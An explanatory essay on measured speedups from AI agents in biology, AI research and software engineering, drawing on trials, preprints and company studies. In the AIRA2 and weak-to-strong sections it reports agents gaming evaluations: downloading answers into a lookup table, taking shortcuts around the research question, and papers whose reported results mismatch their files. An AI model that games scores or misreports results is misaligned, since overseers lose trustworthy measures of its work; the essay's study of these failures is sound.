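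The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three from the list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved the survival of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for non-cancerous control cells. This 18-fold gap, which featured in news coverage, applies to only one of the four leukaemia cell types. A second needed 144 nanomolar, close to the control, and the other two needed 870 and 1,750. A dose high enough to work against those two would do more damage to the healthy cells than to the leukaemia cells.

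In a separate project on liver scarring, experts selected three of Co-Scientist's proposed targets. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring without poisoning the cells in organoids, which are small clumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory.

For the remaining test, scientists who study antibiotic resistance asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They already knew the answer from unpublished experiments. Within two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched it: the DNA uses tails from many different viruses that infect bacteria. The match is impressive, but the scientists had chosen a question they knew had an interesting answer, and Co-Scientist didn't have to run the experiments needed to confirm the hypothesis.

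### 1,946 agents and a mouse brain

In October 2026 OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research released a preprint describing a much larger use of agents to analyse existing data. The data came from an atlas of 1,947 gene disruptions in the brains of young mice, with measurements from more than 7.7 million cells. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026), 1,946 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind model took 32 minutes to connect the effects of each disruption with published research.

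Torres notes in *No. 032* (2026) that each agent worked on one part of the atlas. If all of them ran for the full 32 minutes, together they did about 1,040 hours of work. The task suits this approach because agents can interpret each gene separately.

The preprint estimates that one person would need several months to a year, based on assumed times for reviewing each disruption and each paper rather than on a timed comparison with people.

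Experts compared 20 pairs of reports, one in each pair written by many agents and the other by a single agent, without knowing which was which. In 60 judgments, they preferred the many-agent report 45 times and the single-agent report 10 times, with 5 ties. In the largest workload, the single agent cited 11 sources and the group cited more than 700. This is good evidence for dividing the work among many agents, but the experts didn't compare agents with people, and experts can prefer a report whose biology is wrong.

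The biological leads are still untested. In one, disrupting a gene called Dctn1 increased the activity of genes that help to make cholesterol, which might connect cholesterol transport with the death of brain cells. The researchers say it will take experiments to find out. Even reading the output carefully would take a scientist 487 hours, or about 12 working weeks, at 15 minutes for each of the 1,947 disruptions.

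Stanford researchers took a similar approach to drug trials, assigning one agent to each trial. According to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans*, the system catalogued roughly 50,000 trials in less than a week, which the researchers say could take human teams years. The analysis found that drugs were 48% more likely to reach the market if their targets were concentrated in particular cell types and had switch-like gene activity. The system also used information from before 2025 to propose a lung cancer drug, and a pharmaceutical company independently arrived at the same broad strategy months later. That match is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of the system's other proposals would fail. The Stanford team plans to test this in the laboratory.

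### How accurate fast literature reviews are

Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026) reports that academics at Oxford and Imperial College London claim AI could make reviews nearly 20 times faster, with people still overseeing the work. According to *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, the developers of otto-SR, an agent for systematic reviews, claim it did the equivalent of twelve work-years in two days. But this compares labour with calendar time. A team of 24 people would do twelve work-years in six months.

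False references used to be the best-known problem. A language model that writes from memory can produce a convincing title for a nonexistent paper. A study in *Nature* in February 2026 tested OpenScholar, a system that retrieves papers before it writes. AllMind's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’, funds Nature study* says that other models invented 78–98% of the titles they cited in computer science and biomedicine, and that OpenScholar eliminated the problem in those fields. This is an aggregator's summary, so it is only a rough guide. Retrieval can't guarantee that a real paper supports the sentence that cites it, so somebody still has to check the paper.

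Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that experts preferred OpenScholar's summaries to those by PhD students 51% or 70% of the time, depending on the version. OpenScholar's summaries were also longer, averaging 1,447 or 706 words against the students' 424. The study attributes the preference to their greater breadth and depth. But readers can't easily tell when a summary omits a relevant study, and an omission can change the conclusion of a systematic review, which is supposed to find every relevant study.

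The right measure for a literature search is recall, the share of relevant studies that it finds. Suppose 100 of 10,000 papers are relevant and an agent finds 95 of them, with no false alarms. It has classified 99.95% of the papers correctly but missed 5% of the relevant studies. An agent that rejected every paper would still be 99% accurate. The five missing studies are hard to find among the 9,905 rejected papers. Checking a random 1,000 of those would take more than eight hours at 30 seconds per abstract, and would probably find none of the five.

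The studies that a search agent misses may not be random. Torres describes an experiment in which six language models filled in citations that researchers had removed from 1,746 papers on language processing. The models favoured popular and older papers over recent, specialised ones. An agent with the same bias would tend to miss new and little-known findings.

A fair measure of speed includes the time people spend checking the agent's work. If an agent does a 100-hour review in 5 hours, it appears to be 20 times faster. If people then spend 20 hours checking the result, the total is 25 hours and the true speedup is fourfold. There is no agreement yet on how much checking is enough. Leading organisations for evidence reviews now accept AI, but Farhad Shokraneh, a specialist in systematic reviews, complains in The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* that their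 guidance doesn't tell people how to use AI.

### Choosing what to test

Google DeepMind (2026) called the search for ideas "a significant bottleneck" when it announced the *Nature* paper. For teams with good agents, the bottleneck is shifting towards choosing and testing ideas. In the rough calculation for Robin, the share of time spent on laboratory work rose from 8% of the original cycle to 98% of the shorter one. To go much faster, a team would need more laboratory staff or robots, or a better way to choose its experiments.

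爱范儿's *AI新药摸到返老还童门槛* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic's search for unusual enzymes. 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours collecting more than 200,000 enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20. Scientists did all the laboratory work that followed, and they still don't know what the most striking candidate does.

A laboratory needs fewer tests if it chooses better candidates. It needs ten tests on average to find a success if one candidate in ten works, but three if one in three works. Co-Scientist's results for single drugs against leukaemia, three out of five and one out of three, look good by this standard. However, eight drugs is a small sample, and experts made the final selection each time. To measure what the agents' ranking adds, a laboratory could run the agents' choices, the experts' own choices and a random selection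 through the same test.

Positive results also become less trustworthy when candidates are easy to generate. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a hypothesis that is ready for testing for a broader discovery. A candidate that passes a first test calls for the same caution. Suppose agents supply 1,000 candidates, of which 10 work, and the test detects all 10 but also passes 5% of the rest. About 60 candidates pass, and roughly 50 of them don't work. The laboratory then needs a second, usually slower, round of experiments to find the 10 that do.

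## Running experiments on computers

When an experiment is a computer program, as most are in AI research, an agent can run it as well as propose it, without waiting for cells to grow.

Suppose a team wants a small AI model to train faster without losing accuracy. An AI agent starts with a training program that takes 100 seconds. It edits one part of the code, runs the new version, and measures the training time and the model's accuracy. If the new version takes 97 seconds and the model is just as accurate, the agent keeps that version and edits it next. If it takes 103 seconds, the agent discards it and tries another change to the old version. The agent repeats this process until the budget runs out.

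If an agent takes 5 minutes to write a change and each run takes another 5, it can complete 144 rounds a day. If each run takes 5 hours, it completes fewer than 5, and writing the code instantly would barely help. Agents therefore iterate fastest where runs are short. Runs also have to use little compute, because most changes fail, and the score has to be hard to raise without a real improvement, because an agent that tries hundreds of changes will eventually find a flaw in the scoring, even if it isn't looking for one.

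### Parallel runs and noisy scores

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that runs up to eight of these loops at once, each with its own GPU (the type of chip that trains AI models). The researchers tested it on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model.

The system stores every candidate program with its score. Each free agent receives an earlier candidate to improve, or occasionally two to combine. The chance of picking the candidate ranked r out of N is proportional to (N − r + 1)^5. With ten candidates, the best is picked 45% of the time and the fifth-best 3.5%. Weaker candidates can still be picked because a good idea can lower the score at first. In a competition on predicting the properties of molecules, one change made the results worse. The next agent noticed that training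 had used only 15 minutes of the 9 hours allowed. It trained a larger model for longer and reached bronze-medal level, and later versions reached gold.

The table gives the average percentile rank among the competition's entrants, so 60 means doing better than about 60% of them. All four rows use the same language model.

| Set-up | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
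| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight GPUs, shared results | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight GPUs, no sharing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Eight GPUs, agents score their own work | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Running eight GPUs for 3 hours takes as much computing time as running one for 24. The results were about equally good (59.9 and 56.8, a gap that could be chance), so parallel runs cut the calendar time by a factor of eight. But agents that didn't share their results soon stopped improving, and after 72 hours they were hardly ahead of a single GPU, so the seven extra GPUs had saved time but had not led to a better solution.

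Adding GPUs also helps less and less, and after a day four did about as well as eight. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to their results and derived the best number of agents for a total of C GPU-hours, which is roughly √(0.54 × C) for this model. The best use of 24 GPU-hours is 4 agents working for 6 hours, and the best use of 96 is 7 agents working for about 14 hours. Quadrupling the GPU-hours therefore improves the result but makes the search take about twice as long. Switching to a newer language model raised the 24-hour result from 71.8 to 81.5, while tripling the search time with the old model added only about 4 points.

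The bottom row of the table shows the effect of unreliable scores. Agents divided up the data as they liked and reported their own results, as in earlier systems. Lucky divisions and bugs in the scoring code made some changes look better than they were, and two more days of searching brought no improvement. Random variation alone can make a useless change look good. If an agent tries 100 changes that make no difference, and random variation typically moves each score by 1 point, the best will look about 2.5 points better than the original on average. The agent then keeps that change, builds on it and collects more lucky scores.

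In the other rows, separate software scored every candidate on the same hidden data. Choosing the final program on fresh data made almost no difference, which suggests that noise caused the stalled progress. Earlier researchers had blamed overfitting, meaning that agents tailored their programs to the data used for scoring, but in that case fresh data should have helped.

Hiding the answers from an agent doesn't help if it can find them on the internet. On 20 other research tasks, the system beat the best published result 11 times, but when people read the code, they found only 6 of those results free of problems. In one case the agent had downloaded the answers from a public website and built a lookup table, which scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a previous best of 0.78.

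### Speeding up training code

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

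The figure of 52 depends on how slow the starting code was. Suppose the original took 52 minutes and the model cut that to 1. If the original had taken only 2 minutes, the same final program would have counted as a speedup of 2. Anthropic therefore warns readers not to treat the multiple as a real-world training speedup, and gives more weight to how the model compares with other models and with people. That comparison is impressive, but the human figure represents less than a day's work, so it is weak evidence of what a person could achieve in a month. AI companies have put far more than a day into the code that trains their main models.

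The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much less agents gain when the starting code is already good. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to about 86 seconds, a speedup of 31. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. (One of those agents discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its own settings for months.)

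METR used the contest to try out a measure it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets because they find the easy gains quickly, and worse on large ones because they run out of ideas.

To find the horizon, METR first needed the cost of human progress. It asked two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken them about 140 hours and cut the training time by 9.8% in total. That is roughly 14 hours for each 1%. After also looking at a language model's estimates for other records, METR settled on 16 hours. At $150 an hour this comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. People's expected gain is then

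Gain in % = spending / $2,500

An agent that gains 1% for $1,000 is ahead of people, who spend $2,500 per 1% and so would gain only 0.4% for the same money. If the agent gains another 0.32% and then gets stuck, people catch up when spending reaches 1.32 × $2,500 = $3,300, which is the agent's expenditure horizon.

METR let six models each spend up to five days and $10,000 on the 86-second program. All six seemed to make progress, but when METR ran the programs again, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, as one would expect if an agent keeps its luckiest runs. Their horizons were therefore zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5's was $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8's was the highest.

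Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because each agent had 32 GPUs available throughout. METR expects that a more economical set-up would reduce the cost of the gains but not make them much larger.

The horizons are rough estimates. If people need only $1,000 for each 1% gain in training speed, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 drops from $3,300 to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The size of the gains is more certain. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's estimate of 16 hours for each 1%, one person working full time would gain about 2.5% in a week, so the agents weren't faster than a good contributor on this problem.

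The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads data, but called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on progress in the speedrun. It did not test a person using an agent, who might do much better than either alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

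### Weak teachers and strong students

A project at Anthropic gave agents something closer to a real research question. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. As a stand-in, researchers have a weak model teach a stronger one, and try to get the strong model to perform well despite its teacher's mistakes. They measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

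Gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

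It's impossible to calculate a speedup from this result, because the people stopped at 23% and nobody knows how long they would have needed to reach 97%. The agents also worked far more hours than the two people, who would have worked only 168 hours between them in a week even at 12 hours a day each. But $22 an hour is cheap for research labour, and the agents succeeded in research directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

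The set-up suited the loop because both models were small enough for each training run to take less than two hours, and a remote server scored every idea. Agents shared findings on a forum and could copy each other's code. The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without this, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and did much worse, though still almost three times as well as the people. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because when left to themselves they often tested an idea with little compute before running a larger experiment.

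Agents could submit as many answers as they liked, so the 97% may include some luck. Results on other tasks are a stricter test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, while the second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and Wen and colleagues report an improvement of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They tried only one idea, with a simple way of extracting the model's judgments, so a better attempt might succeed. They also acknowledge that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they work with.

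Some agents ignored the research question. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the teacher. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code were correct, but ran them instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Limiting the number of submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

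In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and flattery. The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. This is an encouraging sign that methods discovered by agents can work at other scales, although people had again chosen the benchmarks.

### Questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no score to optimise. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data.

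For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate GPU budget. The original authors then graded the two resulting papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. Their first ideas resembled the authors' early ideas, but they tested them on small datasets, often hand-picked or artificial, and abandoned them when the tests failed. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. In the other project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist.

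Each agent also sent its drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, even though they had plenty of time to start again. Neither agent used even half of its budget for the model. To check whether the software around the model was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, but its paper had similar faults.

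Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result instead of admitting they had nothing worth publishing. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Still, running experiments on only a handful of convenient examples would be a serious flaw regardless of who graded the papers.

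A larger study supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write a total of 117 computer science papers. The agents chose their own ideas within 13 broad topics. The papers cost about $9 each and took an average of 4 hours with the fastest agent and 13 hours with the slowest.

An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers about the same as human papers, but it could hardly tell accepted human papers from rejected ones. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.34 for a sample of human papers that a leading conference had rejected and 5.59 for a sample the conference had accepted. The conference's own reviewers had put the two human samples 1.5 points apart.

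Scores fell for all three agents when AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs. Reported results didn't match the underlying files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Codex usually reported its results accurately, but many of its experiments were too small to be conclusive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. At $9 a paper, agents can produce almost unlimited manuscripts, but someone still has to check the files to find out which results are real.

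### What separates the successes from the failures

The nine agents that succeeded with weak teachers used an older model than the agents that failed on the NeurIPS questions (Claude Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.8) and had five days instead of six, so neither a better model nor more time explains their success. They spent more money, but the failed Opus 4.8 agents left most of their budget unspent.

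The bigger difference is how much judgment people supplied in advance. Before the nine agents started, researchers had chosen the question, defined success as a single number, selected the datasets, removed the shortcuts they could think of and assigned nine starting directions. The agents on the NeurIPS questions had to decide what would count as a fair test, and whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too small. Both groups of agents tended to settle on an approach too early, but in the first project the assigned directions and frequent scores made up for this.

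A score also gives clearer feedback than a review. If one method recovers 40% of the gap and another recovers 60%, the agent can build on the second. A review might list a fatal flaw next to a dozen minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents gave all of these comments similar weight, so the agents fixed the minor problems without fixing the fatal flaw.

Other evidence also suggests that agents are weak at research decisions. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares agents' choices with those behind 152 papers that a leading conference selected for talks. In 456 attempts, the agents often failed to reach the researchers' key decisions. This is weaker evidence than bad results would be, because a different decision isn't necessarily a worse one.

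Anthropic tested the quality of such decisions more directly, using records of its researchers' work with Claude. At 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, a Claude judge that knew how the work had ended preferred the next step proposed by Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Anthropic chose these points because the researchers had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgment overall. At 127 other points, where the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An agent like this could be useful for a second opinion, but a team that always followed its advice would abandon many good decisions.

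How much this slows AI research depends on how much of the work people can measure with a score. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much work at the leading companies depends on open-ended questions like theirs. Their results therefore can't rule out a large speedup from agents that only do well-defined tasks.

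Even then, people have to build the scores. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in their own field to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. Suppose a team needs 10 days to build a reliable score and 40 days to search for a better method by hand. If agents do the search in 5 days, the project takes 15 days instead of 50, a speedup of 3.3. The winning method may also need a trial on a full-sized model, which is how people learned that the weak-teacher method didn't carry over. If that trial takes 10 days, the project takes 25 days instead of 60, and the speedup falls to 2.4.

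## Writing, reviewing and releasing software

Software tools log nearly every step of the work, so researchers can trace how much of a gain in coding speed remains by the time people use the result.

### From request to release

Suppose a user reports that a calendar app shows the wrong day in some time zones. A developer reproduces the fault, edits the code and adds a test that would have caught it. She saves her edits as a commit, a labelled set of changes that she can undo later. She opens a pull request to ask the team to include her commit in the shared code. Software runs the tests, and a colleague reads the change, asks for corrections if necessary and approves it. The developer merges it into the shared code, where it waits until the team packages a new version, called a release. The user still sees the wrong day until he installs that release.

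An agent can take a simple fault like this one from report to pull request in minutes. How long the later steps take depends on how much the team trusts the change and how often it releases new versions.

### Trials with and without AI

The best-known early trial found that AI slowed developers down. In the first half of 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with models such as Claude 3.5, according to Platformer. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, but the tasks with AI had taken 19% longer.

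That result is out of date because the models were much weaker than today's. The developers' misjudgment still matters because many current claims about speed rely on the same kind of estimate.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reported these results in February:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
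|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time is a speedup of about 1.2x (1 / 0.82). Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup, mainly because developers had become very attached to AI.

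Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. These developers probably included some of the people who benefit most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

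For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand, and AI cuts eight of them to 9 hours each and the other two to 1 hour each. AI then reduces the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If she leaves the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%, from 80 hours to 72.

Running several agents at once makes time hard to record. If a developer works on one task while an agent works on another, and she records the same hour for both, the trial counts two hours of work and AI looks slower than it was. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the hardest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

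METR points out that these problems seem to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI, so the trial has the least data on the people who stand to gain most from it. METR has considered assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

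Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent put the increase in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked. Angels Den, an investment site, reports that the median claim about speed was 3 times and that only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. "Cadillac tasks", such as building a quick dashboard for some data, could explain why the figure for speed is higher. METR doubts the size of the reported gains. In its first trial, developers had misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

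### A company that doubled its pull requests

Researchers can avoid the problem of refusal by observing people who use AI as they like, but they then lose random assignment. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineering output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

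The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company may have contributed, so He et al. compared developers who started using AI with others at the company whose use of AI didn't change in the same months. If adopters went from 20 pull requests to 30 while the others went from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI would be a factor of 30 / 24 = 1.25 instead of 1.5.

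The main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Only about 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with further use. This may explain why short studies find smaller gains, but better models released over the same months may also have contributed. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how heavily to use AI, and a productive month can lead to heavy use as well as result from it. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14–18%, and one of those results could be due to chance. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

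The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The number of new features grew faster than the number of routine changes, and bug fixes grew fastest of all, but it's unclear from the data whether developers were repairing old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

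Output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. That fits the slowdown in METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature projects. In old code, much of the difficulty is knowing why earlier developers made particular choices, and the code often doesn't record their reasons.

Monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7 times. The cost per pull request therefore rose about twelvefold, to roughly $19, which is still cheap compared with a developer's time.

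### Why human review becomes the queue

Reviewers have to work out what a change does, how it affects the rest of the program and whether the team wants it. An agent can write the change much faster, but it doesn't make any of this easier. At the company He and colleagues studied, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. As the earlier queue arithmetic shows, a reviewer with little spare time can't absorb such an increase without long delays.

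The company coped by letting more changes through without human review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half.

Careful reviewing increased, even though it covered a smaller percentage of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. Of these, the number with written comments from a reviewer rose from about 39 to 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

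Individual changes didn't move through the process any faster. He and colleagues compared pull requests labelled as written by AI with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-labelled ones waited about 15% longer for a first human review and then took about 20% longer to be merged or closed. The time from first commit to pull request was only 3% shorter. That figure understates the time saved on coding, because an agent may have written most of the code before the first commit. The company's throughput doubled even though the average cycle time for comparable changes rose.

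The longest delays also grew. Before volume rose sharply, the slowest tenth of changes with a commented review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. This threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The same threshold for all changes also fell after a peak, but only because more of them skipped careful review.

So far there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Both measures are coarse. Developers usually undo a change when it causes an obvious problem soon after merging, so the share of undone changes doesn't reflect slower damage, such as code that nobody on the team understands. A stable merge rate is also less reassuring when fewer people check what gets merged.

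The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines more than 2,000 code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a small number of prolific contributors cause it. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also reports that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review.

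### What automated review catches

If AI could review code reliably, the queue would largely disappear. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI review on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. An agent received the code as it stood at the time, without being told that it contained a bug, and listed its findings in order of severity. It succeeded if one of its first five findings described the known bug.

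The best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those people discovered later. The lower figure may be more impressive, because the original reviewers had missed all of those bugs. An agent can therefore be useful as an extra reviewer even if it isn't good enough to be the only one.

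An agent working alone would still miss many bugs. If one change in ten contains a serious bug and a team merges 300 changes a week, then at its rate in the test the best agent would catch about 22 of the 30 serious bugs and miss 8. The test is also a poor measure of false alarms, since an agent could pass with one correct finding and four useless ones, and people would have to read all five.

Results fell by up to 25.5 points on 800 pull requests from a large company's private code. Finding those bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project that wasn't in the change itself. Agents may also have seen some of the open-source code and its later fixes during training. They also did worse on large, varied changes, which take people longest to review. Agents sometimes accepted a misleading description of what a change did.

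More computing power improves detection only to a limited extent. Telling agents to explore the code more thoroughly improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. Having several agents work together improved it by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. Yang and colleagues recommend giving agents more knowledge of the project and having people focus on complex changes.

Catching bugs also doesn't necessarily save reviewers time. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems, but not more major ones, and didn't finish sooner. In another study, of 4,335 pull requests at companies, developers acted on many of the automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close. Reviewers who read the AI's comments and still check the whole change have more work than before, so automated review shortens the queue only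 if they trust it enough to skip some of their own checks.

### From merged code to software people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain from AI tools remains at each stage of development. They combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with data on when those developers adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when AI was less common. The table gives the increase for adopters of each type of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended.

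| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

With AI, these developers' releases rose by 30%, far less than their lines of code. The top row is especially hard to interpret because each commit now contains about six times as many lines. Some of that increase may come from larger pieces of work, and some from wordier code.

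The 30% figure could understate the gain to users, because a team may put more improvements into each release without releasing more often. Developers may also adopt new tools when they are about to start a busy project, which the matching can't fully rule out. Demirer and colleagues found no sign that adopters were already speeding up beforehand, and ran the same analysis on non-AI tools as a check.

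They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. The model fits the data with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that comes after it. With this elasticity, the earlier formula for researcher uplift gives a person who spends half her time coding an uplift of about 2.0 if she codes 10 times faster, and no more than 2.5 however fast she codes.

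Kwa considered 0.5 the lowest plausible value when he estimated uplift at Anthropic. His value concerns how people divide their own time, whereas the lower one concerns successive stages of production.

Released software still has to reach users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in three of the four large app marketplaces they examined and changed little in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of them, and more of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. People also have limited time for apps, so a better app might mostly take users from another one. These figures leave out software that companies write for their own use, where many of the gains may be.

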